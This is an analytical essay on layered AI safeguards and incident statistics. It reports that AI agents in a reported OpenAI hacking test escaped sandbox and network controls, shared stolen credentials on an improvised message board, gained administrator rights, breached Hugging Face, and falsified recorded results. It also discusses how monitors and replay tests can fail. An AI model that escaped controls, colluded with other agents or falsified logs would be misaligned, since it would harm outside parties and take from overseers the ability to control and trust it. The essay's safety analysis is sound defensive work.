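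OpenAI now aims to send serious alerts about a model's behaviour within 30 minutes, and expects its staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of the alert. If these rules had applied on 19 July, then even with an hour's delay the tests would have stopped by about 13:00, before the agents read the secrets at 14:43.

### What the layers shared

Artifactory connected layers that looked separate, because agents could use it to get past both the sandbox and the network controls, and also to exchange messages. To take an invented rate, if 1 test in 20 used a package service with a flaw that let agents bypass both controls, agents would get out in about 1 test in 20, however good the sandbox and the network controls were. The flaws were dormant failures until an agent looked for them. Willison (2026) notes that JFrog's release notes for the repaired version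 list eight vulnerabilities, so fixing one on 5 July left several others.

Many workloads also used the same Artifactory credentials. These let agents write messages that all the others could read, without exploiting any flaw. The credentials were also the starting point for gaining administrator rights on 26 June. OpenAI removed the shared credentials in early July, but agents soon found another way to leave messages, using only the permissions for installing packages.

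The most important connection was between the agents themselves. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, which would have forced each to find its own way through every layer. But the agent that found working Hugging Face credentials posted them for the others. The same agent then found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal internal files, and a different agent was the first to take control of a server. Once its method of running commands was available, others used it on more machines. Within hours of the first discovery about the servers, the share of agents on the message board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%.

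Sharing discoveries can make a group of agents far more likely to break in, as a rough calculation shows. If a break-in requires three discoveries and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each one, a single agent has a one in a billion chance of making all three. Among 20,000 isolated agents, the chance that at least one makes all three is about 1 in 50,000. If the agents share what they find, the group needs to make each discovery only once, and a break-in is almost certain.

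Real discoveries are not independent in this way, and Wijk and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped. Agents sometimes overwrote one another's work or crashed while running risky experiments for the group. Still, a developer that tests its sandbox with one agent at a time can greatly underestimate how often a large group will escape.

The agents' discoveries also survived the repairs. The rebuild on 6 July erased the old message board, but the research model had been in training while that board was in use, and its agents started a new one within three days. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator rights. Replacing a broken part restores an industrial safeguard, but OpenAI also had to deal with what the models had learned and what they had left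 behind.

OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this research environment. It now requires isolation in both the sandbox and the wider computer cluster, with controls meant to keep a compromised system from changing its own network limits. Those controls matter because the two network barriers would again share a weakness if one stolen administrator account could open both.

### Whether production safeguards would have caught the agents

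OpenAI maintains that its product safeguards would have detected the incident and that its classifiers, for example, would have flagged the agents' answers in ExploitGym as unsafe. This is plausible, and Wijk and colleagues also think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions. But hacking was the assigned task, so a classifier that reacts to hacking would also have flagged an agent that followed the rules and stayed in its sandbox. Blocking whatever it flagged would have prevented the attack but also made the test impossible.

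Such classifiers also hindered defenders during the incident. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff used an open model on their own computers instead. Wijk and colleagues also had trouble with OpenAI's classifiers until the company gave them access without these restrictions.

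The hundredfold drop comes from an evaluation OpenAI created after the incident. It measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. With the system prompt and harness from OpenAI's products, this tendency "can drop over 100x". (A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent and gives it tools.) The report attributes the drop to the ChatGPT harness in one place and to the Codex harness in another, where it also describes the experiments as preliminary. It doesn't give the underlying rates or the number of runs.

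The ratio alone doesn't show whether such a test would be safe. Suppose that 20,000 agents work separately and that 1 in 1,000 would attack outside systems. A hundredfold drop would lower that rate to 1 in 100,000, leaving an 18% chance that at least one agent attacks. If the original rate was 1 in 100, the same drop would leave an 86% chance. In July, one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others.

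OpenAI also doesn't say whether the agents in this evaluation had access to a message board. In the real incident, agents typically joined the attack after finding the board. If the evaluation ran each agent alone, it left out a lot of what led agents to attack, much as Boeing's simulator tests left out the faulty sensor and the false warnings it caused.

Even so, the result suggests an easy improvement. A test of hacking ability has to run without classifiers that block hacking, but it can probably keep a prompt that tells the model which systems are off limits, since the test isn't meant to measure attacks on other companies. Such a prompt can't be the main protection, because the ExploitGym instructions already told agents to use only the intended vulnerability, and the agents ignored that instruction.

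The last of these safeguards is a model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI reports that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. That could be enough, because an attack takes many steps. If the reviewer independently caught 60% of dangerous actions and an attack needed ten, only about 1 attack in 10,000 would get through. But if it consistently missed one type of action, agents could learn to rely on that type and tell other agents about it. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs or the rate of false alarms, which would both help in judging this safeguard.

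### What a replay can show

OpenAI tested the reviewing model by replaying the incident, which means it gave the model records of the events and checked whether it reacted. The company also says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It doesn't explain how it reached that conclusion, but a replay is the obvious method.

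A replay is most informative when the safeguard fails. These agents openly discussed cheating in their reasoning, so a monitor that missed them would clearly be inadequate. If the safeguard reacts, the replay shows how early it recognises this behaviour, which is useful because an alert on 10 July would have left time to act.

However, the developer already knows what to look for. Staff who have studied an attack for weeks can write a monitor that detects it, but that doesn't show how well the monitor would detect an attack nobody has seen. Having many transcripts doesn't solve this. If a monitor caught all 1,300 agents, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 0.23%, but only if the agents were independent trials. The agents copied methods from one another, so their transcripts are closer to a single trial.

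The recorded agents also can't respond to the new safeguard. If a reviewer had blocked their first attempt, they would have tried something else, and the rest of the transcript would no longer apply. In July, for example, after Hugging Face's scanner rejected files containing stolen credentials, agents altered the files. A fairer test would run new agents against the safeguard in a closed copy of the environment.

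Records can also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 agents had falsified the recorded result of some action, mostly in small and obvious trials. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors use. The two statements may refer to different logs, but the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators did contain falsified results. The agents left visible traces when they set up the deception and seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, so monitoring that reasoning looks promising. More successful tampering might not have left such traces.

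AI reviewers can be unreliable, as Wijk and colleagues found in their own work. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. A second AI reviewer then suggested that the first had been too critical.

A replay also leaves out the people who receive the alert. On 27 June the tool worked, and the responders understood what the agents were doing but let them continue. The monitor and the staff form a single layer, so a more sensitive monitor alone would not have changed that decision. OpenAI could use unannounced drills to measure how staff respond, preferably during a busy week when they are also dealing with false alarms.

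The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether a developer's planned countermeasures would address the causes of an incident. The investigation at OpenAI did not cover that question, and no outside researchers have checked OpenAI's claims about its safeguards in this way.

### Causes that several developers could share

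Some of what went wrong at OpenAI could happen elsewhere for the same reasons. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, and OpenAI says cheating on tasks occurs in all current leading models. Outside researchers created ExploitGym, and they estimate that about 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Any developer that uses it unchanged therefore gives its agents some impossible tasks. The flaws in Artifactory were also present for every other developer that relied on the same version.

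Outside contractors could make developers even more likely to fail together. OpenAI ran this test on its own research systems and did not blame a contractor in its report. But suppose one contractor sets up tests for three developers, each with a 1 in 10 chance per year of running a test with an accidental route to the internet. If half of that risk comes from a template the contractor uses for everyone, the developers resemble three layers with a beta factor of 0.5. All three will then have such a test in about 1 year in 20, instead of the 1 in 1,000 expected if their risks were independent.

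The same problem affects incident counts. Three escapes at three companies could be three separate failures, which would suggest that sandboxes in general are weak. But if all three came from one contractor's template, they are closer to a single failure, and correcting the template might prevent most repeats. To tell which is the case, investigators need to know who configured each test, which software the agents could reach and whether the developers used the same supplier.

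## What failure records and tests leave out

Incident counts can mislead even when every entry is accurate, because some events are more likely than others to be recorded. Statisticians call this a selection effect. One contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The evening before, managers compared earlier flights with damaged seals and found no sign that cold was a danger. They had left out the flights without damage, all of which had launched in milder weather.

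Public records of AI incidents also consist mostly of cases in which safeguards failed, and hardly anyone outside AI companies knows how many attempts the same safeguards stopped.

### The Challenger's second seal

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets consisted of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. If hot gas got past the first O-ring, the second was supposed to stop it. NASA at first classified the joint as "1R", meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup.

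Engineers already had reason to doubt the backup O-ring. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes a 1977 test in which engineers filled a rocket casing with water under high pressure. The pressure bent the joint open instead of closing it as the designers had expected, which widened the gap that both O-rings had to seal. Once the pressure in a firing rocket reached about 40% of its maximum, the second O-ring could lose contact with the metal.

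By one NASA manager's account, the second O-ring in a joint with unfavourable dimensions was a dependable backup only for about the first 170 milliseconds after ignition. Cold rubber is harder and takes longer to settle into place. If cold delayed the first seal, the second might be needed when it could no longer take over. A test of the second O-ring just after ignition would have measured P(B), its chance of failing, but the crew's safety depended on P(B given A), the chance that it would fail after the first had failed slowly.

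NASA removed the "R" in December 1982 and three months later waived its own rule requiring a backup, but managers kept counting on the second seal. In February 1985, a summary for NASA's top-level flight review still called the damage an acceptable risk because of "limited exposure and redundancy". That April, the first O-ring in a nozzle joint never sealed, and hot gas eroded the second. In the memo *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality*, Boisjoly (1985) warned his superiors at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, that if this happened in a joint between segments, the outcome would be "a jump ball".

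The routine leak test may have made joint damage more likely. Technicians forced air between the two O-rings to check that they were tight. In the first nine flights, when the test pressure was mostly 50 or 100 pounds per square inch, inspectors found damage in only one joint between segments. After NASA raised the pressure to 200, 6 of the next 15 flights had such damage. Engineers suspected that the air was blowing holes in the putty that protected the O-rings, and that jets of hot gas then passed through those holes.

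### The missing flights

The forecast for the Challenger's launch was 31°F (−1°C), 22°F colder than at any earlier launch. Engineers and managers discussed the cold for three hours by telephone. They looked at the seven flights with damaged O-rings in the joints between booster segments. The coldest of these, at 53°F, had the most damage, but a flight at 75°F also had more than most. On a chart of damage against temperature, the points formed a rough U, and they concluded that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect. They left the undamaged flights off the chart because they thought those flights contributed no information. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley later analysed the data in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989; introduction reprinted in Cherry's *Challenger*).

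With those flights included, the pattern is hard to miss. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with 3 of the 19 at 66°F or above. (The Commission gives 3 of 20, apparently counting a flight whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.) If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 23 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

C(7,4) / C(23,4) = 35 / 8,855

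or 1 in 253, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k flights from n. The higher leak-test pressure can't explain this away. All four cold flights came after the increase, but so did eleven warmer ones. Among these 15 flights, six had damage, and the chance that they would include the four coldest is still only 1 in 91. Both figures somewhat exaggerate the evidence, because the dividing line at 63°F comes from looking at the data.

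Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used logistic regression, which relates the probability p that an O-ring suffers damage to the temperature t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − bt

Applied to the 23 flights that Simonoff (1999) lists, this gives a = 5.085 and b = 0.1156. At 60°F, p is 0.14, so the expected number of damaged O-rings among the six primary ones in these joints is slightly less than one. At 31°F, p is 0.82, and the expected number is about five.

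Damaged seals don't always fail completely, so the three statisticians also estimated the probability of a catastrophic joint failure. They put it at 13% or more at 31°F, and at 2% or more at 60°F. The 31°F estimate is uncertain because it extends a curve far below the temperature of the coldest flight on record. But NASA didn't need a precise number to justify waiting for a warmer day, because every cold flight had come back with damaged seals and this launch would be much colder.

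### NASA's estimates and the flight record

Before the Challenger accident, NASA estimated that it would lose one shuttle in 10,000 flights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, by Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reports that working engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. A range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, or 1 in 24. NASA officials dismissed this record because those rockets had carried no crew. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything."

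NASA eventually flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, or about 1 in 68 flights. The second was Columbia in 2003, a loss that *Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) attributes to debris that damaged its heat protection during ascent. If the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

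The 24 successful flights before the Challenger were much weaker evidence than they seemed. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used everything NASA had learned in 30 years to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. Orr (2015) gives her results as 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 for one of the last. Hamlin found little improvement over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main dangers. At a constant risk of 1 in 12, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is

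(11/12)²⁴ ≈ 0.12

so NASA could have had this record with a fair amount of luck. By the rule of three, it only ruled out risks above about 1 in 8.

The space shuttle's damaged O-rings were more informative than its safe landings. In one test, an O-ring failed only when engineers cut it three times as deep as the erosion on an earlier flight. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, and that nobody understood why the damage varied so much from flight to flight. So the erosion on the next flight could be three times as deep.

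### What a record of accidents contains

The effect of leaving out successes is easy to calculate for safeguard layers. Suppose two independent layers each fail on 10% of 10,000 demands. On average, both fail on 100 demands, which end in accidents. Only the first fails on 900, only the second fails on 900, and both work on the remaining 8,100.

Someone who studies only the accidents sees the 100 demands on which both layers failed, but not the 9,900 that at least one layer stopped. The same record could come from independent layers that each fail on 1% of a million demands, or from layers that each fail on 1% of 10,000 demands but always fail together. Details of the accidents can distinguish these possibilities only if they reveal a shared cause.

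Near-miss reports help only if people file them as reliably as accident reports. The table shows what four kinds of record would contain for the same two layers, A and B.

| Events in the record | Number | A failed in | B failed when A failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All demands | 10,000 | 10% | 10% |
| All failures of at least one layer | 1,900 | 53% | 10% |
| All accidents, and 1 in 20 other failures | 190 | 76% | 69% |
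| Accidents only | 100 | 100% | 100% |

The third row resembles many real records, which omit near misses more often than accidents because accidents are harder to hide or forget. Layers A and B share no weaknesses, but B appears to fail in 69% of the cases in which A failed, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that they have most of their weaknesses in common.

The second row can lead an analyst to the opposite mistake, concluding that each layer is especially good at catching what the other misses. Each layer failed in 53% of the recorded events, so independence would seem to imply that both failed in 28% of them, but both failed in only 5%. This gap arises only because the records omit the 8,100 demands on which both layers worked.

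Nuclear regulators reduce these problems by requiring plants to report many partial failures and scoring precursors by how close they came to an accident. They also count tests and operating hours, which provide the denominator for failure rates.

### AI incidents in autumn 2026

On 26 September 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models had acted in problematic ways. Mills's unnamed sources said that models had escaped sandboxes, hijacked websites and tried to get around monitors. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm outside the companies, and many were not yet public. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had published the first reports under its new disclosure framework, covering six incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going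 rogue*).

The difference between six and tens of thousands doesn't by itself show that OpenAI was hiding failures. The larger number covers several organisations and very different kinds of events. Some are failed attempts, in which a safeguard may have worked. Others come from tests in which researchers were trying to make a model misbehave.

The number of demands is also unknown. Mills's sources said the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. If there were 30,000 incidents, the rate would be 10% over 300,000 runs but 1% over 3 million. Neither rate would be a probability of failure on demand, because most runs probably gave the model no reason to test its limits. An incident count can also double because a company runs twice as many tests or looks more carefully at old ones.

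Anthropic has published at least one figure as a rate. Its Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs in a test where it could not solve its task without escaping. The figure doesn't show how often the model would try to escape during ordinary work, or how often a sandbox would contain it.

OpenAI is now searching its records month by month for more cases. It has about 50 petabytes of data to review and has notified more than 100 organisations, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. The company expects the work to take months and describes most cases found so far as low in severity, according to Mint's *OpenAI is going month by month through rogue AI agent activity*. This search is a far better source than complaints from victims. Still, the first cases may not be typical of the rest, because an agent that tries the same login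 a thousand times is easier to find than one that succeeds on its first attempt.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that on 20 September a research model in training got past OpenAI's network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic "kill switch" then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. The public knows about the failed switch because the monitor worked. If incidents usually come to light through monitors, the record will make monitors look more reliable than they are.

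Reporting delays also distort trends. OpenAI took 84 days to tell an Australian government agency that its agents had breached one of the agency's websites. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* reports that companies have announced most such incidents weeks or months after they came to light. If every incident took 84 days to become public, a chart by date of occurrence would show none in the most recent 84 days, which readers could easily mistake for an improvement.

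People outside AI companies often rely on public databases. The AI Incident Database collects cases mainly from news articles that users and editors submit, and the OECD's incident monitor uses software to search the news. Both show what kinds of failure are possible, but their totals depend on what journalists cover. A chatbot that insults a celebrity will probably be recorded, but a classifier that lets through a weapons recipe may not be, since neither the user nor the company has much reason to publicise it.

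Tests don't depend on news reports, but they often leave out the safeguards. In the July 2026 hacking tests, for example, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that its customers' models run with. Such a test can show how often a safeguard would be needed, but estimating how often it fails requires testing with the safeguard on, using attempts like those the model or its users would make.

### What reporting laws require

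Several laws now require developers to report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of event:

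- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
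- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

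Most of these definitions depend on harm, so they mainly capture accidents. If an agent escapes its sandbox but a network block stops it before it harms anyone, one layer has failed, yet the developer will usually have nothing to report. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. Under California's definitions it would probably qualify only through the fourth category, and lawyers could argue about whether it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Regulators will learn about the worst failures sooner, but they won't be able to calculate failure rates from the reports because the laws don't require developers to report how many times their safeguards were called on.

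### Outcomes without survivors

No reporting law can help with an event that leaves nobody to report it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this biases estimates of extinction risks such as asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions. Let P be the probability that a certain catastrophe happens in some long period, and Q the probability that humanity survives it. Among the possible histories that end with people looking back, the share that includes the catastrophe is

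PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11. The catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening, but ten out of eleven groups of survivors would find no trace of it in their past. Survivors who took 1 in 11 as its probability would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows with the lethality of the catastrophe, and if nobody can survive it, every surviving group has a clean record however high the risk is.

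Critics reply that people's survival over a long period is itself some evidence that the danger was low. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a similar case, in which a whole firing squad misses a prisoner. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

The disagreement is about which probability to use when updating on a clean record. Suppose a catastrophe that nobody survives has probability P. One side uses the probability that humanity both survives and has a clean record. This is 1 − P, which is higher when the risk is low, so the record counts as evidence of safety. The other side takes survival as given and uses the probability of a clean record among survivors, which is 1 whatever P is, so the record is not evidence of safety. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor, in *SSA Rejects Anthropic Shadow, Too*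 (2023), argued that the two best-known theories of how to reason about one's own existence both count against the anthropic shadow.

The firing-squad reply seems persuasive for someone who really is uncertain about the risk, but philosophers have not settled the question. Researchers can partly avoid the question by using evidence that doesn't depend on human survival. For example, craters on the Moon record asteroid impacts whether or not anyone on Earth survived them.

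For AI safeguards, the dispute matters only for outcomes that would kill nearly everyone. Escaped agents and leaked weapons instructions have so far not been deadly enough to keep people from reporting them. Capable AI agents have existed for only a few years, so the absence of an extinction-level failure would be weak evidence of safety even without an anthropic shadow.

### When the argument is wrong

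Where records are missing, developers have to rely on arguments about why a failure is unlikely. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) points out that the conclusion of such an argument holds only if the argument is sound. If X is the accident and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument concludes that the risk is one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if there were such a flaw. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times larger than the risk the argument gives. Reducing the calculated risk to one in a trillion would change almost nothing, whereas having another team check the argument might. (Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues applied to experts' claims, uses the same formula and assumes the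 worst, that a flawed argument means certain failure.)

A prediction can be wrong because of a flaw in the theory, in the simplified model of the situation or in the calculation. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to have a yield of about 6 megatons, but the yield was 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion, and perfect arithmetic would not have corrected that error.

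P(not A) is hard to estimate, but past predictions give some guidance. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compared the known risks of several technologies with the total risk that later became apparent.

| System | Total risk divided by known risk |
|---|---|
| Shuttle, before the 25th flight | 5 |
| Shuttle, before the 87th flight | 3 |
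| Early Soyuz and Molniya rockets | 10 |
| Early Atlas rockets | 3 |
| Early Delta rockets | about 1 |
| Nuclear reactors in the 1970s | 4 to 10 |

Delta did well because its designers started from the older Thor rocket and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. For the launch vehicles that Benjamin and colleagues examined, total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers found and removed the causes of failure.

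An AI developer could apply a similar margin to a new safeguard, multiplying a calculated failure rate of 1% by 5 or 10. But these factors come mostly from systems with fairly high failure rates, and the formula shows why they don't carry over to very low rates. In the example above, the right factor was about 1,000. The factors also come from rockets and reactors whose worst failures everyone could see. A developer that doesn't notice its safeguard failing can't remove the causes, so the risk may never halve, however many times the safeguard is used.

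### Planting known cases

Testers can make up for missing records by creating demands on purpose and counting how many the safeguard stops. The US Department of Homeland Security does this at airports. In 2015, ABC News reported that the department's undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 tests. Ordinary records could not have revealed this, because a screener who misses a weapon doesn't know to report it. Testers also know how many attempts they made, so they can calculate a failure rate. If the 70 tests were a fair sample of such attempts, the true failure rate was between about 88% and 99%.

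The investigators may not have been a fair sample of real attackers, who might be less skilled and less familiar with the checkpoints. The GAO's tests of chatbots had the same weakness and produced only four results. A covert test needs many attempts that vary in skill and method, and the testers should choose these attempts before seeing which ones work.

Airports also use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. This allows many more tests at little cost, but it can change the performance it measures. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment in which people searched pictures for certain objects. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If testers insert too many weapon images, screeners will expect them and do better than usual. Inserting some regularly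 may also keep screeners more alert in general, which is a benefit for as long as the tests continue.

AI developers could plant known cases in the material their monitors and reviewers examine, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. Suppose a developer adds 200 recordings of agents breaking rules and the monitor flags 160 of them, or 80%. If the monitor also flags 80 real incidents in the same period, there were probably about 80/0.8 = 100 real incidents, including about 20 that it missed. The planted cases also test whether staff respond in time.

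Testing a monitor with planted cases works only if those cases are as hard to detect as real ones. Developers will tend to plant the kinds of misbehaviour they already know, which their monitors are probably best at detecting. A monitor that is a language model may also recognise an artificial case and treat it differently. Using lightly altered versions of real incidents, including ones the monitor originally missed, would reduce both problems.

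### Estimating missed events from overlap

Two monitors that examine the same events can give an estimate even without planted cases. Biologists use this method to count fish. They catch some, mark them and release them, then see what share of a second catch has marks. Suppose that monitor A flags 80 real incidents, monitor B flags 60, and 48 of these are the same. A therefore found 48 of B's 60, or 80%. If B's incidents are a fair sample of all incidents, A found 80% of the total, which must be

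80 / 0.8 = 80 × 60 / 48 = 100

The two monitors together flagged 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different incidents out of an estimated total of about 100, so about eight escaped both. The overlap varies by chance, so the total could be anywhere from about 92 to 108.

The much larger uncertainty is whether the monitors miss incidents independently. If there were another 50 incidents of a kind that neither monitor can detect, the counts would be the same, and the estimate would still be 100 when the true total was 150.

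The estimate is too low whenever some incidents are harder to detect than others, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for programs, even if the monitors have no complete blind spot. Suppose each monitor catches 70% of 100 easy incidents and 10% of 100 hard ones, so that it flags 80 in total. If the monitors work independently within each group, they have 49 easy incidents and one hard one in common. The formula then gives 80 × 80 / 50 = 128 incidents, although there were 200.

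If the monitors look for different things, they will flag fewer of the same incidents, and the estimate will be too high. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because the other monitor usually won't flag them. If ten of A's 80 flags were false alarms that B did not raise, the correct estimate would be 70 × 60 / 48, or about 88. Before using the formula, someone therefore has to check every flag and decide which ones refer to the same incident. In a swarm of hundreds of agents, it may be unclear whether two flags do.

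Planted cases can help correct the estimate. Suppose a developer plants 100 cases. A finds 67 and B finds 50, including 40 that both find. The overlap formula gives a total of 67 × 50 / 40, or about 84, which is 16% too low. If the formula underestimates real incidents by the same proportion, the 100 estimated above should be about 120, of which the monitors missed 28 instead of eight. The correction still leaves out any kind of incident that neither monitor can detect and nobody thought to plant.
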